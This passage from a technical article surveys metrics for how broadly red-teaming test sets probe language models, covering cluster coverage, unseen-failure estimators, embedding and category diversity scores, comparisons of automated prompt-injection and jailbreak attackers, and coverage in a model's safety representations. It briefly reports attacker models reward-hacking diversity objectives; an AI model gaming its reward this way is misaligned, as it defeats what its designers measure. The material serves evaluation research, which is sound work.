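A small radius means that every reference prompt has a test prompt close by. The radius can reveal a large cluster with only one test prompt at its edge, a problem that cluster coverage hides. But a single odd reference prompt can determine the radius. Suppose that in the invented example, the 910 prompts in the covered clusters all have a test prompt within 0.30. In the missed clusters, 89 prompts are between 0.40 and 0.60 from their nearest test prompt, and the last is a string of gibberish at 0.85. The radius is then 0.85, but removing the gibberish would lower it to 0.60 or less. The 95th percentile of the distances is more stable. It lies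 between 0.40 and 0.60 with or without the gibberish, which still reveals the gap in coverage.

All three measures work with any representation from the previous section. RACC, which uses safety-related directions, also has criteria based on clusters.

### Why test sets must be the same size

Larger test sets reach more clusters even if their prompts are no more varied, so comparing sets of different sizes directly would overstate the larger set's breadth. Suppose 0.5% of the prompts from some source fall in a particular small cluster. A set of 200 prompts from that source has a 63% chance of reaching the cluster, and a set of 400 has an 87% chance.

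Suppose a second team tests with 400 prompts and reaches 16 of the 20 clusters in the invented example. For a fair comparison with the first team's 14, a tester can draw many random subsets of 200 from the 400 and average the number of clusters they reach. An exact formula gives the same answer. If cluster $j$ contains $n_j$ of the $M$ test prompts, the expected number of clusters in a random subset of $m$ prompts is

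$$\sum_{j}\left[1 - \binom{M-n_j}{m}\bigg/\binom{M}{m}\right].$$

If 12 of the second team's clusters contain at least ten prompts each, almost every subset will reach all 12. Two more clusters contain two prompts each, and a subset has about a 75% chance of reaching each of them. The last two contain one prompt each, and the chance of reaching each is 50%. The expected number of clusters reached is about 12 + 1.5 + 1 = 14.5, so most of the second team's lead came from writing more prompts.

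Damianakis and Psounis applied this kind of correction to technique coverage on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. Their attacker, AutoPI, tries every PIAtlas sub-technique in turn. Across all its successes, AutoPI covered 31 of 34 techniques. PIMiner, which reuses a library of strategies, covered 22, and CtH, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, covered 21. When they compared the attackers at 98 successes each, averaging over 5,000 random subsets, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and CtH 16.5. This reduced AutoPI's lead over PIMiner from nine techniques to 2.5.

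Sample size can reverse the ranking. With eight successes each, PIMiner averaged 14.3 techniques and AutoPI 10.1, but from about 60 successes on, AutoPI covered more. PIMiner combines more techniques in each attack, so its first few successes cover many techniques and later ones mostly repeat them. Plotting coverage against sample size shows this reversal, which a comparison at one size would miss. Some diversity metrics, such as the Vendi score, also grow with sample size, so comparisons that use them need the same caution.

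### Estimating how much is still unseen

Subsampling makes two test sets comparable but doesn't show how much both have missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they sample animals and want to know how many species they haven't caught. Marcel Böhme applied their methods to software testing in *STADS* (2018), treating each test input as a captured animal and each kind of program behaviour as a species. For red teaming, the natural equivalent is to treat each successful attack as an animal and the kind of failure it causes as its species.

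The main idea is that the rarest finds contain almost all the information about what is missing. A failure kind that turned up 20 times was never likely to escape notice, but one that turned up once could easily have been missed, and others like it probably were. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of successes, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next success belongs to a new kind is

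$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

To see why, suppose we remove one success at random from the collection. The chance that its kind doesn't appear among the remaining $n-1$ is exactly $f_1/n$. The removed success stands in for the next one, but it is compared with $n-1$ successes instead of $n$, so the estimate is slightly too high on average.

Suppose a red team has 60 successes that fall into 22 failure kinds, nine of which have been seen only once. The estimated chance that the next success will be of a new kind is 9/60, or 15%. The chance per attempt is lower, because not every attempt succeeds. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is about 1.5%.

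Chao1 estimates the total number of kinds. With $S$ kinds seen so far and $f_2$ of them seen exactly twice,

$$\hat{S}_{\text{Chao1}} = S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

Here that gives 22 + 81/12 = 28.75, or about 29 kinds, of which roughly seven remain unseen. (*STADS* also multiplies the added term by $(n-1)/n$, which makes almost no difference here.) The formula follows from assuming that the rare kinds are all about equally common. If some are much rarer than others, the true total tends to be higher, so statisticians treat Chao1 as a lower bound. Estimating what remains unseen can also change comparisons. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) ranked language models by their knowledge of mathematical theorems, and the ranking changed when it added the estimated number of unseen theorems.

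The two estimates can also help a team decide whether to continue. *STADS* gives a formula for the number of new kinds to expect from $m$ further successes, where $u$ is the estimated number of unseen kinds. An equivalent form is

$$u - u\left(\frac{nu}{nu + f_1}\right)^{m}.$$

The invented team should find about five of the seven missing kinds in its next 60 successes. Ecologists usually advise against extrapolating beyond twice the current sample size. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that a related formula, the Good-Toulmin estimate, works well up to that point but can become unstable beyond it.

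These formulas assume that each success belongs to one kind. If an attack can have several labels, such as role-play and a false claim of authority, *STADS* instead divides the number of labels seen once by the total number of labels assigned.

With only 60 successes, the estimates are rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses Good-Turing to study false statements by language models and gives an error bound that holds for any distribution. For 60 successes at 95% confidence, the bound is about ±0.67, which is too wide to be useful for an estimate of 0.15. The typical error is much smaller. *STADS* cites a result that the mean squared error is below $1/n$, which implies a typical error of at most about 0.13 here, but that is nearly as large as the estimate.

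An estimate that is too high on average can still be too low for a particular team. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, simulated a program with 20 equally common defects. After 25 reports, the estimated chance of finding a new defect averaged 29.3%, slightly above the true average of 27.7%. But the estimate matched or exceeded the true value in only 53% of the simulated samples.

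### Finer clusters make more seem unseen

The estimates also depend on how finely the team divides its successes. If the team splits the same 60 successes into narrower clusters, so that 30 clusters now contain one success each, the estimated chance that the next success is new rises from 15% to 50%, even though the attacks and the model haven't changed. The estimate can range from zero, if all the successes count as one kind, to 100%, if each counts as its own kind.

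Spangher, Ho and colleagues met this problem in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), where they used the same estimators to count the short instructions that improve a prompt. They had to decide when two instructions were similar enough to count as one, and looser matching gave a bounded total from the same data.

Ordinary coverage also depends on the number of clusters. A set of 200 test prompts can't reach more than 200 clusters, so dividing the 1,000 reference prompts into 500 clusters would cap the test set's coverage at 40%, however varied its prompts were.

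No clustering algorithm can determine the right level of detail, because it depends on what the clusters are for. To count the separate weaknesses that need fixing, a developer should group failures that one repair would fix, which requires investigating their causes. A developer who doesn't know the causes can at least repeat the analysis at several levels of detail. *Clustering without clusters* does this by running HDBSCAN with minimum cluster sizes from 0.25% to 12% of the data, recording the number of clusters and the share of points labeled as noise each time. If one test set has the highest coverage at every level, the exact setting matters less.

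### Adaptive attackers break the assumptions

Good-Turing and Chao1 assume independent draws from a fixed source, so that each successful attack has the same chance of belonging to a given kind, whatever came before it. A team that samples prompts at random from a fixed collection comes close to meeting this assumption, but an adaptive attacker violates it by using earlier results to choose its next attempt.

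Suppose the attacker in the invented example rewords each of the nine attacks behind the failures seen only once, and each reworded attack succeeds in the same way as the original. The team now has 69 successes and no kind of failure seen only once. The estimated chance of a new kind drops from 15% to zero, and Chao1 drops from 29 to 22, even though the attacker explored nothing new.

Software testers have seen similar errors. The main example in *STADS* uses AFL, a program that tests other programs by altering earlier inputs and keeping those that reach new code. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 execution paths in an image library, 447 of them once and 70 twice, which gives a Chao1 estimate of about 6,370 paths in total. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to about 5,200. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, which was well below the first estimate but enough to show that the second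 was too low. AFL had already run more than 60 million inputs by the first estimate, far more than most red teams can run.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for non-adaptive testing systematically and substantially underestimate the remaining risk when the search adapts. The chance of finding a given error rises as the search learns, so past results understate the chance of finding it later. A tester using these estimators might need to run orders of magnitude more tests to reach the estimated level of risk. The paper proposes corrected estimators for software testing, not for attacks on language models.

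With an attacker model, the estimate could also be too high. Zymet and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between successful requests over each run. Against Mistral-7B, the aggressive version's similarity rose from 0.147 in its first 500 successes to 0.332 by the end, while the subtle version's stayed between 0.148 and 0.159. The aggressive version was narrowing its search, so many of the kinds it found only once may date from its broader early phase. An estimate based on the whole run could therefore overstate its chance of finding something new.

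One remedy is to stop the attacker from learning and then collect a fresh sample. Zymet and colleagues froze their trained networks for 5,000 attempts on a different target, though they did so to test whether the learned strategies transferred. A Good-Turing estimate would be easier to defend if it used the successes from a run like that.

A team can also report what its attacker found after each number of attempts, without extrapolating. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun et al., 2026) records how many attack strategies it took to break each scenario, up to a limit of ten, and plots the share of scenarios broken within each number. These curves don't require the attempts to be independent, but they count only the first success in each scenario. To measure coverage, a team could similarly plot the number of distinct kinds of failure found against the number of attempts.

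### What no known prompt can reveal

Clusters fitted to a reference set of known prompts leave out any region where that set has no prompts. A test set can therefore reach 100% coverage without including any kind of attack that the reference set lacks, and collecting more prompts of the familiar kinds doesn't fix this.

Test prompts that fall outside every cluster are a partial exception. They show that the test included a kind of prompt the reference set didn't, though someone still has to think of that kind of prompt first. A tester can add them to the reference set and fit the clusters again, but this changes the denominator for every earlier result. If the new prompts form a 21st cluster and the others stay the same, the first team's coverage falls from 14/20 to 14/21, or from 0.70 to 0.67.

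Estimates of what remains unseen have the same limit. *STADS* restricts its statistical claims to inputs that the testing program can generate, and Spangher and colleagues restrict theirs to what their own sampling process could still draw. The 15% in the invented example is therefore the chance that this attacker's next success will be new to this team. If the attacker writes only in English, a weakness that appears only in Zulu doesn't affect the estimate, however many successes the team collects.

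## How do diversity metrics differ from coverage, and when do they disagree?

Diversity metrics compare the prompts in a test set only with each other, which avoids the limits of a reference set. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) distinguishes reference-based metrics, which measure how well a sample covers some other collection, from reference-free metrics, which measure the variety within the sample. A team can compute a reference-free metric without collecting reference prompts or fitting clusters. But the metric has no denominator, so it can't show how much the team left out.

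### Word overlap and average distance

Self-BLEU measures how much the texts in a set repeat each other's wording. It builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's short phrases also appear in one or more reference texts. *Texygen* (2018), a platform for comparing text generators, introduced the "self" version, which treats the rest of the set as the references for each text in turn. For a set $V$,

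$$\text{Self-BLEU}(V) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{t \in V} \text{BLEU}(t,\, V \setminus \{t\}).$$

Lower Self-BLEU scores mean more diversity, though some papers report one minus the score so that higher is better. The score depends heavily on the maximum length of the phrases compared. For one generator in *Texygen*, it was 0.950 with phrases of up to two words and 0.489 with phrases of up to five. The score also tends to rise with the size of the set, since each text has more references to match. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) therefore averages it over random subsets of equal size, which is similar to the correction for cluster counts.

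Two attacks that make the same argument in different words share few phrases, so Self-BLEU scores them as diverse. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) also cites work in which the metric poorly detected mode collapse, where a generator keeps producing a few kinds of output.

Mean pairwise cosine distance uses embeddings instead of words. If $K_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between prompts $i$ and $j$, then for $n$ prompts

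$$\bar d = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}(1-K_{ij}).$$

The cosine distance between two embeddings is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. With an ordinary sentence encoder, it mostly measures difference in topic. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) tries to isolate the attack by taking each successful prompt's embedding and subtracting the embedding of the nearest unsuccessful prompt. It then averages the straight-line distances between the resulting vectors. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports overall diversity and diversity of style separately for the same attacks. It also prints sample attacks, because diversity is hard to measure.

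### A worked comparison

Average similarity can hide how similarity is distributed. The Vendi score and geometric diversity use more of the information in the similarity matrix $K$, which holds the similarity between each pair of prompts. Both depend on the matrix's eigenvalues, which describe how the set's variation divides among independent directions. Only one eigenvalue is nonzero if all $n$ prompts are identical, and all $n$ eigenvalues are equal if the prompts are completely unrelated.

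For the Vendi score, Friedman and Dieng divide $K$ by $n$, so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to 1 and can serve as shares. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

This gives an effective number of different prompts, from 1 when all are identical to $n$ when all are unrelated. The similarity function must give every prompt a similarity of 1 with itself, and the resulting similarity matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. Cosine similarity meets both conditions.

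Geometric diversity is the determinant of $K$, which equals the product of its eigenvalues before they are divided by $n$. It is also the squared volume of the shape that the prompts' vectors span. Two vectors of length 1 span a parallelogram whose squared area is one minus the square of their cosine similarity. *DeepGD* (2023) uses this measure to select varied inputs for testing neural networks, and *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) preferred it to two other diversity metrics for image inputs.

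Two invented sets of four prompts show how the metrics differ. The first set contains two pairs of identical prompts, with zero similarity between the pairs. In the second set, any two prompts have a similarity of one third.

| | Two identical pairs | All similarities one third |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of $K$ | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 |
| Mean distance | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Vendi score | 2.0 | 3.46 |
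| Determinant | 0 | 0.59 |

Two sets of four prompts can have the same mean pairwise distance even though half the prompts in one set are redundant. Each set has six pairs. In the first set, two pairs have distance 0 and four have distance 1, which averages to 0.67. In the second, all six pairs have distance 0.67.

The first set's Vendi score of 2.0 equals the number of different prompts in it. The second set scores 3.46 out of 4 because its prompts overlap but none repeats another. The determinant is zero for the first set because copies add no volume. It would still be zero if only one prompt had a copy and the other two were unrelated to it and to each other, though the Vendi score would rise to 2.83. The determinant therefore can't distinguish a set with one duplicate from a set full of them. It is also zero whenever a set has more prompts than the embedding has dimensions, which makes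 it unsuitable for large test sets unless the tester selects a subset first.

Friedman and Dieng point out that the mean distance also becomes less sensitive as diversity increases. In a large test set divided equally among 20 unrelated groups, the mean distance is about 0.95. Doubling the number of groups to 40 raises it only to about 0.975, while the Vendi score doubles from 20 to 40.

### Variety across named categories

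If a team has already labelled its attacks, it can measure diversity over the labels instead. He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, do this for the vulnerabilities that their system confirmed. If a share $p_k$ of the vulnerabilities falls in category $k$, and there are $K$ categories, the two metrics are

$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k}{\ln K}, \qquad D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2.$$

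The first is normalised entropy, which is 1 when the vulnerabilities are spread evenly over all $K$ categories and 0 when they all fall in one. The second is the Gini-Simpson index, the chance that two randomly chosen vulnerabilities belong to different categories. He et al. report a version corrected for small samples, which replaces $\sum_k p_k^2$ with the fraction of pairs of distinct vulnerabilities that share a category.

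Category entropy and the Gini-Simpson index are closely related to the embedding metrics. Suppose two attacks have a similarity of 1 if they share a category and 0 otherwise. The Vendi score is then the exponential of the entropy (before dividing by $\ln K$), and the mean pairwise distance is the corrected Gini-Simpson index. The main difference is that the embedding metrics use similarities computed by an encoder, while the category metrics depend on how someone defined the categories.

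He and colleagues ran *ASPIRE* with four attacker models and calculated both metrics for injection methods and for consequences. Normalised entropy over methods was similar for all four models, at 0.765 to 0.794, but entropy over consequences ranged from 0.593 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 0.903 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The successes of Flash-Lite, the weaker model, were concentrated in fewer kinds of harm, which the figures for methods alone would not have shown.

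One recommendation is to report both entropy and Gini-Simpson. The stated reason is that entropy heavily penalises missing a rare category, while Gini-Simpson mainly reflects the most common ones. Entropy is more sensitive to a missing category, but the penalty can still be small. Suppose there are ten categories, and a team has 11 successes in each of nine, then finds its first success in the tenth. Normalised entropy rises from 0.954 to 0.969 and Gini-Simpson from 0.889 to 0.891. Coverage rises from 90% to 100%, so counting the categories with at least one success is a better way to check whether any have been missed.

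Normalised entropy also depends on the choice of $K$. Twenty successes split equally between two techniques have a normalised entropy of 1 if $K$ is the number of techniques found, but about 0.20 if $K$ is 34, the number of techniques in PIAtlas. Only the second choice of $K$ includes the 32 techniques with no successes.

### How a narrow test can look more diverse

Suppose two test sets each have 200 prompts, and the reference set has 20 clusters. Prompts in the same cluster are identical, and prompts in different clusters are unrelated. The first test set has 187 prompts in one cluster and one prompt in each of 13 others. The second has 100 prompts in each of two clusters. Coverage is 70% for the first set and 10% for the second, but both diversity metrics are higher for the second set. Its mean pairwise distance is 0.50, compared with 0.13 for the first, and its Vendi score is 2.0, compared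 with 1.5.

Coverage disagrees with both diversity metrics because, unlike them, it does not account for how many prompts each cluster receives. A developer could reasonably worry about either set, since the first has very few prompts in 13 of its clusters and the second has none in 18 clusters.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers a partial remedy by adding a setting, the order $q$, that controls how much rare items count:

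$$\text{VS}_q = \Big(\sum_i \lambda_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

The ordinary score is the limit as $q$ approaches 1. The paper recommends an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and an infinite order for detecting duplicates. At $q = 0.1$, the first set scores about 11 and the second still scores 2, so the score ranks the two sets in the same order as coverage does. But it doesn't show that the reference set has 20 clusters, or which ones the team missed.

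Counting clusters doesn't measure coverage if the clusters come from the test set itself. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, sampled ten answers per prompt from two versions of Llama-3-8B and counted the groups of answers with different meanings. The original model averaged 8.13 groups, and the version trained to follow instructions averaged 2.58. The instruction-trained model therefore repeats itself more, but the counts don't measure what share of the possible answers either model reached. The full study used 11 diversity metrics because no single metric gives a complete evaluation.

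Rewording attacks can also raise diversity scores without adding a new kind of attack. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) reports that attacker models tend to "reward-hack" diversity objectives, learning to raise the score without doing what the designers wanted. Damianakis and Psounis give changing letter case and adding irrelevant prefixes as examples. These edits don't raise technique coverage because the technique stays the same.

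*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with average distance. An earlier method rewarded an attacker model for the average distance between each new prompt and all its previous ones. After 10,000 prompts, one more copy of an unusual prompt hardly changes that average, so the attacker can repeat the prompt and keep getting the reward. *DiveR-CT* instead averages over the 16 nearest previous prompts, so the reward falls quickly when the attacker repeats itself.

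When Zhao and colleagues switched back to averaging over the full history, the mean distance between successful attacks rose from 0.391 to 0.411, but every other diversity metric got worse. One minus Self-BLEU fell from 0.834 to 0.792, a rescaled phrase-based Vendi score fell from 0.964 to 0.896, and an embedding-based Vendi score fell from 0.123 to 0.117. The changes in mean distance and the embedding-based Vendi score are both within the variation between training runs, so the experiment is only weak evidence of a trade-off. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) tracks both the diversity of attacks and their success rate during training.

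### AutoPI's circularity checks

Technique coverage can also be biased towards an attacker built from the taxonomy used for scoring. AutoPI gives its attacker model the definition of each PIAtlas sub-technique, and the score then counts PIAtlas techniques. An attacker whose injections vary in ways that PIAtlas doesn't list gets no credit for that variety.

They reduced this bias partly by labelling the injections blind. Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful injection from its text, without information about its attacker or intended technique. A label counted if at least two calls agreed on it. Of the 132 labelled successes from AutoPI's basic sweep of the taxonomy, 73% received the sub-technique AutoPI had requested and 85% received one in the right class, so the labels don't simply repeat the instructions. But the attacker and labelling models worked from the same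 definitions, which may make AutoPI's injections easier to recognise than a rival's.

In the other two checks, Damianakis and Psounis compared attackers at an equal number of successes and measured diversity without the taxonomy. For the second, they masked the goal of each injection and identifiers such as names, addresses and account numbers, so that differences in subject wouldn't count as variety. They embedded the masked texts with the steered F2LLM encoder and repeated the analysis with the unsteered Qwen3.

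The table gives the results on AgentDojo with the steered encoder. Each row averages over subsets of 98 successes, because the benchmark's own fixed injection succeeds in 98 scenarios. The AutoDojo attacker uses a language model to improve its injections by trial and error.

| Attacker | Techniques | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full search | 22.9 | 0.47 | 9.7 |
| AutoPI, basic sweep | 21.3 | 0.43 | 6.7 |
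| PIMiner | 20.4 | 0.45 | 9.7 |
| AutoDojo | 18.9 | 0.26 | 3.4 |
| CtH | 16.5 | 0.32 | 5.9 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the fixed injection | 14.9 | 0.41 | 8.0 |

The rankings by technique coverage and by Vendi score only partly match. AutoPI's full search ranks first on both, tied with PIMiner on Vendi score. The version of AutoPI that only rewrites the fixed injection covers the fewest techniques but has the third-highest Vendi score. The rank correlation between the two metrics is about 0.43, but six attackers are too few to establish a general relationship. With Qwen3, PIMiner has the highest Vendi score, at 13.9, while AutoPI's full search, its rewriting-only version and CtH score between 10.6 and 11.8.

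Duplicates explain part of the mismatch. AutoPI tries the benchmark's fixed injection first and stops if it works, so 98 of the basic sweep's 230 labelled successes are the same text once the goal is masked. That many copies sharply lower the Vendi score but don't reduce technique coverage. Damianakis and Psounis therefore repeated the comparison without the scenarios that the fixed injection breaks, using 132 successes per attacker. AutoPI's full search then covered 26.0 techniques to PIMiner's 20.8, and it had higher mean distances and Vendi scores than the other attackers with both encoders. With the steered encoder, its Vendi score was 14.9 and PIMiner's was 10.1. This second comparison better tests what the search adds, but a team that ran AutoPI would still get all the copies.

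On IPI Arena, a smaller benchmark, coverage and diversity disagree in the other direction. With eight successes each, PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques and AutoPI's full search covered 8.8, but AutoPI had a slightly higher Vendi score with the steered encoder (5.39 against 5.12). As on AgentDojo, a small sample favours PIMiner on coverage because each of its injections uses about five techniques, against fewer than two for AutoPI, even if PIMiner repeats the same combination.

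To measure this repetition, Damianakis and Psounis also report the mean Jaccard distance between the technique sets of two successes, which is the fraction of techniques in either set that the two don't share. On AgentDojo, it was 0.75 for AutoPI's full search, 0.60 for PIMiner and 0.33 for CtH. The measure somewhat favours AutoPI because its lists of techniques are shorter, and shorter lists overlap less.

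The checks make it unlikely that AutoPI's breadth is purely an artefact of its taxonomy. The Qwen3 results are stronger evidence of this than those from the steered encoder. Although the calculation uses no labels, the steered encoder is not fully independent of the taxonomy, because its clusters matched the PIAtlas labels best in the earlier comparison of encoders.

### Embedding distance or named categories?

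*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) argues that prompts with distant embeddings aren't necessarily different kinds of attack. Their embeddings may be far apart because the prompts differ in subject or sentence structure, even if they use the same style to seek the same category of harm. The paper instead defines diversity by a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, and counts how many of the 154 cells contain a prompt.

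The QDRT paper compares its method with GFlowNets, an earlier way of training attackers that encourages diversity through embeddings. Across three target models, QDRT filled 96% to 98% of the cells and GFlowNets filled 74% to 80%. REINFORCE, which has no diversity objective, filled 58% to 68%. Encouraging embedding diversity may therefore produce some variety of style and risk, though GFlowNets and REINFORCE also differ in other ways.

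QDRT's training rewards the attackers for filling the same cells that the evaluation counts, so its lead raises the same concern about circularity as AutoPI's. QDRT still had the best combined score for quality and diversity when Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the attack styles, so the result is less likely to depend on one judge's quirks. But the new judge used the same list of styles, and Wang and colleagues leave the effect of changing the list to future work.

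Fixed categories can also hide new kinds of attack. The judge in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* must assign every prompt to one of the 11 styles, so it would label a prompt in an unlisted style as one of those, much as k-means assigns every outlier to a cluster. Zhao and colleagues criticise such methods for relying on experts to design the categories in advance. When they gave their own method, *DiveR-CT*, a safety classifier that recognises more topics, it found cybersecurity attacks it had missed before. The competing methods missed them even with the new classifier.

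This supports the case for searching by distance, since nobody had instructed the attacker to look for cybersecurity attacks. But the attacks appeared only once the classifier could label them as unsafe, so a search without named categories can still depend on which categories its classifier can detect.

*Jailbreak-Zero*, a paper on automated red teaming, treats risk coverage and semantic diversity as separate objectives and studies the trade-offs between them. Testers can also report both kinds of measure and look at where they disagree. If embedding diversity is high but the prompts use few techniques, this suggests that the attacker is changing topics or wording. Testers should read any prompt that is far from all others with the same label, because it may use a technique missing from the taxonomy.

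| Measure | Needs | Rewards | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU (low) | Only the texts | Different wording | Repeated attacks in new words |
| Mean pairwise distance | An encoder | Prompts that are far apart on average | Copies within distant groups; regions with no prompts |
| Vendi score | An encoder or another similarity function | Many dissimilar prompts in even proportions | Rare kinds, at the usual order; regions with no prompts |
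| Geometric diversity | A similarity matrix, with no more prompts than dimensions | Prompts that all differ from each other | All other variety, once the set contains one exact copy |
| Normalised entropy | Categories and labels | An even spread over the categories | Unlisted kinds; differences within a category |
| Gini-Simpson index | Categories and labels | No small group of categories dominating | Rare and unlisted kinds |
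| Technique coverage | A taxonomy, labels and attack results | At least one success with each technique | Unlisted techniques; repetition |
| Representational coverage | A reference set, a representation and clusters | At least one prompt in each cluster | Regions absent from the reference set; thin testing within a cluster |

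## What does coverage in a model's own safety representations measure?

A red team with access to the target's internals can measure coverage in the target's hidden states instead of in a separate encoder. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with "safety representations", which are directions in the hidden states that are supposed to carry information about harm. The first version of the paper called the method RACA.

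Wei and colleagues began with three requirements for a coverage score. A reworded version of a prompt already in the test set should add little to the score, and so should a harmless prompt. A prompt that gets a harmful answer should add more than an ordinary harmful prompt. The third requirement differs from code coverage, where a line counts as run whether or not the test exposes a fault.

### Finding the safety directions

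The method starts with a calibration set, by default 100 harmful prompts, which serves as the reference set. In RACA, these came from the same benchmark as the test prompts (without overlapping them), with priority for prompts that had succeeded against the target. The target processes each prompt, and the method records its hidden states at layers 15 to 18, near the middle of the model. At each layer, it subtracts the calibration set's average $\mu_0$ and uses PCA to find the 64 directions in which the calibration prompts vary most. The activation of a prompt $x$ on direction $v_j$ is then

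$$f_j(x) = v_j^{\top}\,(h(x) - \mu_0),$$

where $h(x)$ is the prompt's hidden state. This reduces several thousand numbers per layer to 64. The final scores are averages over the four layers.

RACC's calibration prompts are all harmful, so centring removes much of what they have in common and leaves mainly the differences between them. The resulting directions are therefore more likely to separate kinds of harmful request than to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. A tester would normally find a direction of the second kind by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, as Joad and colleagues did for refusal.

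A case study on Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model, fits this reading. Wei and colleagues labelled five of the top ten directions by examining the prompts that activated each one most strongly. The labels were deception, workplace harassment, sexual content, weapons and self-harm. The two prompts they display for sexual content only ask for explanations of concepts, so that direction seems to track the subject more than the harm. The two for deception come from different benchmark categories, but both concern misleading the public. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find concepts that the benchmark's labels miss.

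### The six criteria

Each criterion is a share between 0 and 1. The first three concern single directions, and the other three concern combinations of directions.

| Criterion | What it counts | Default setting |
|---|---|---|
| SFC | Directions on which at least one test prompt has an activation above a threshold | Threshold 5.0 |
| TKFC | Directions that are among the $k$ strongest for at least one test prompt | $k = 2$ |
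| FIC | Intervals of activation reached, after dividing each direction's calibration range into bins | 10 bins |
| SCC (cluster coverage) | Clusters that contain at least one test prompt | 32 clusters |
| PCC | Pairs of directions on which one test prompt exceeds a threshold | Threshold 2.5 |
| CBC (cluster-boundary coverage) | Clusters with at least one test prompt far from the centroid | Distance 8.0 |

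The two cluster criteria use 32 centroids fitted to the calibration prompts. SCC is the ordinary cluster coverage from earlier, with the clusters in safety space. CBC counts a cluster only if a test prompt lands more than a distance $\delta$ from its centroid. Let $z(t)$ be the vector of a test prompt's 64 activations, $c(t)$ the cluster with the nearest centroid, and $\mu_m$ the centroid of cluster $m$. For a test set $T$ at one layer,

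$$\text{CBC}(T) = \frac{1}{32}\,\big|\{\,c(t) : t \in T,\ \lVert z(t) - \mu_{c(t)} \rVert > \delta\,\}\big|.$$

The idea is that prompts between established clusters may fall where the model's safety training is least clear.

Suppose there were only four directions, and a prompt had activations of 6, 3, 1 and −2. It would cover one of the four directions under SFC, two of the four under TKFC, one of six pairs under PCC and four of 40 intervals under FIC. If it were 9 away from its nearest centroid, it would cover one cluster under both SCC and CBC. If it were 6 away, it would cover the cluster only under SCC. A reworded copy with nearly the same activations might add an interval or two but nothing else.

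Wei and colleagues combine the criteria by averaging their percentage gains over the starting score. The individual average uses the first three criteria, the compositional average uses the last three, and the RACC average uses all six. On one benchmark, for example, Vicuna's starting test set reached about 28 of the 32 clusters, so reaching one more is a gain of 3.57%.

### Harmless prompts add little to the score

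The main experiment uses three open-weight models with about seven billion parameters each: Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7b-chat and Qwen-2.5-7b-chat. The harmful prompts come from SorryBench, which has more than 400 prompts in 44 categories, and from the toxic part of ORBench, which has thousands of prompts in ten categories. The harmless prompts come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Wei and colleagues started with a plain set of harmful requests, added prompts of one kind or replaced part of the set with them, and measured the change in coverage.

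For comparison, they averaged five neuron-level criteria, which measure the activity of individual neurons or whole layers without selecting for safety. The table shows the average change across the three models.

| Change to the test set | SorryBench, RACC | SorryBench, neuron-level | ORBench, RACC | ORBench, neuron-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add ordinary harmful prompts | +5.82% | +8.75% | +11.02% | +7.90% |
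| Add reworded prompts | +1.74% | +7.77% | +6.74% | +21.65% |
| Add harmless prompts | +0.76% | +21.56% | +2.68% | +43.26% |
| Add successful jailbreaks | +7.67% | +9.60% | +17.89% | +12.89% |
| Replace some with reworded prompts | −7.00% | −0.60% | −8.34% | +6.73% |
| Replace some with harmless prompts | −4.90% | +16.76% | −9.57% | +30.35% |
| Replace some with successful jailbreaks | +3.32% | +1.58% | +11.28% | +0.70% |

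The clearest result is for harmless prompts. On average, neuron-level coverage rises more when a tester adds everyday instructions to a safety test than when they add harmful requests. RACC largely avoids this problem. However, Alpaca's prompts are a fairly easy check, because most of them have nothing to do with the subjects in a safety benchmark. Harmless questions on sensitive subjects would have been harder.

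RACC is only partly insensitive to rewording. On ORBench, reworded prompts added about 60% as much coverage as new harmful prompts did. In RACA's test of the larger Vicuna-13B on SorryBench, reworded prompts added more coverage than new harmful prompts did (2.61% against 1.40%).

Successful jailbreaks increase coverage clearly more than ordinary harmful prompts do on ORBench, but only slightly more on SorryBench. Cluster coverage on SorryBench rose 7.26% with jailbreaks and 5.97% with ordinary harmful prompts, a difference of about a third of a cluster. RACA describes the jailbreak prompts as the remaining benchmark prompts that the target answered without refusing. If so, many may be undisguised requests, and the experiment would provide little evidence about whether RACC can distinguish jailbreak techniques.

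### Two applications without a random baseline

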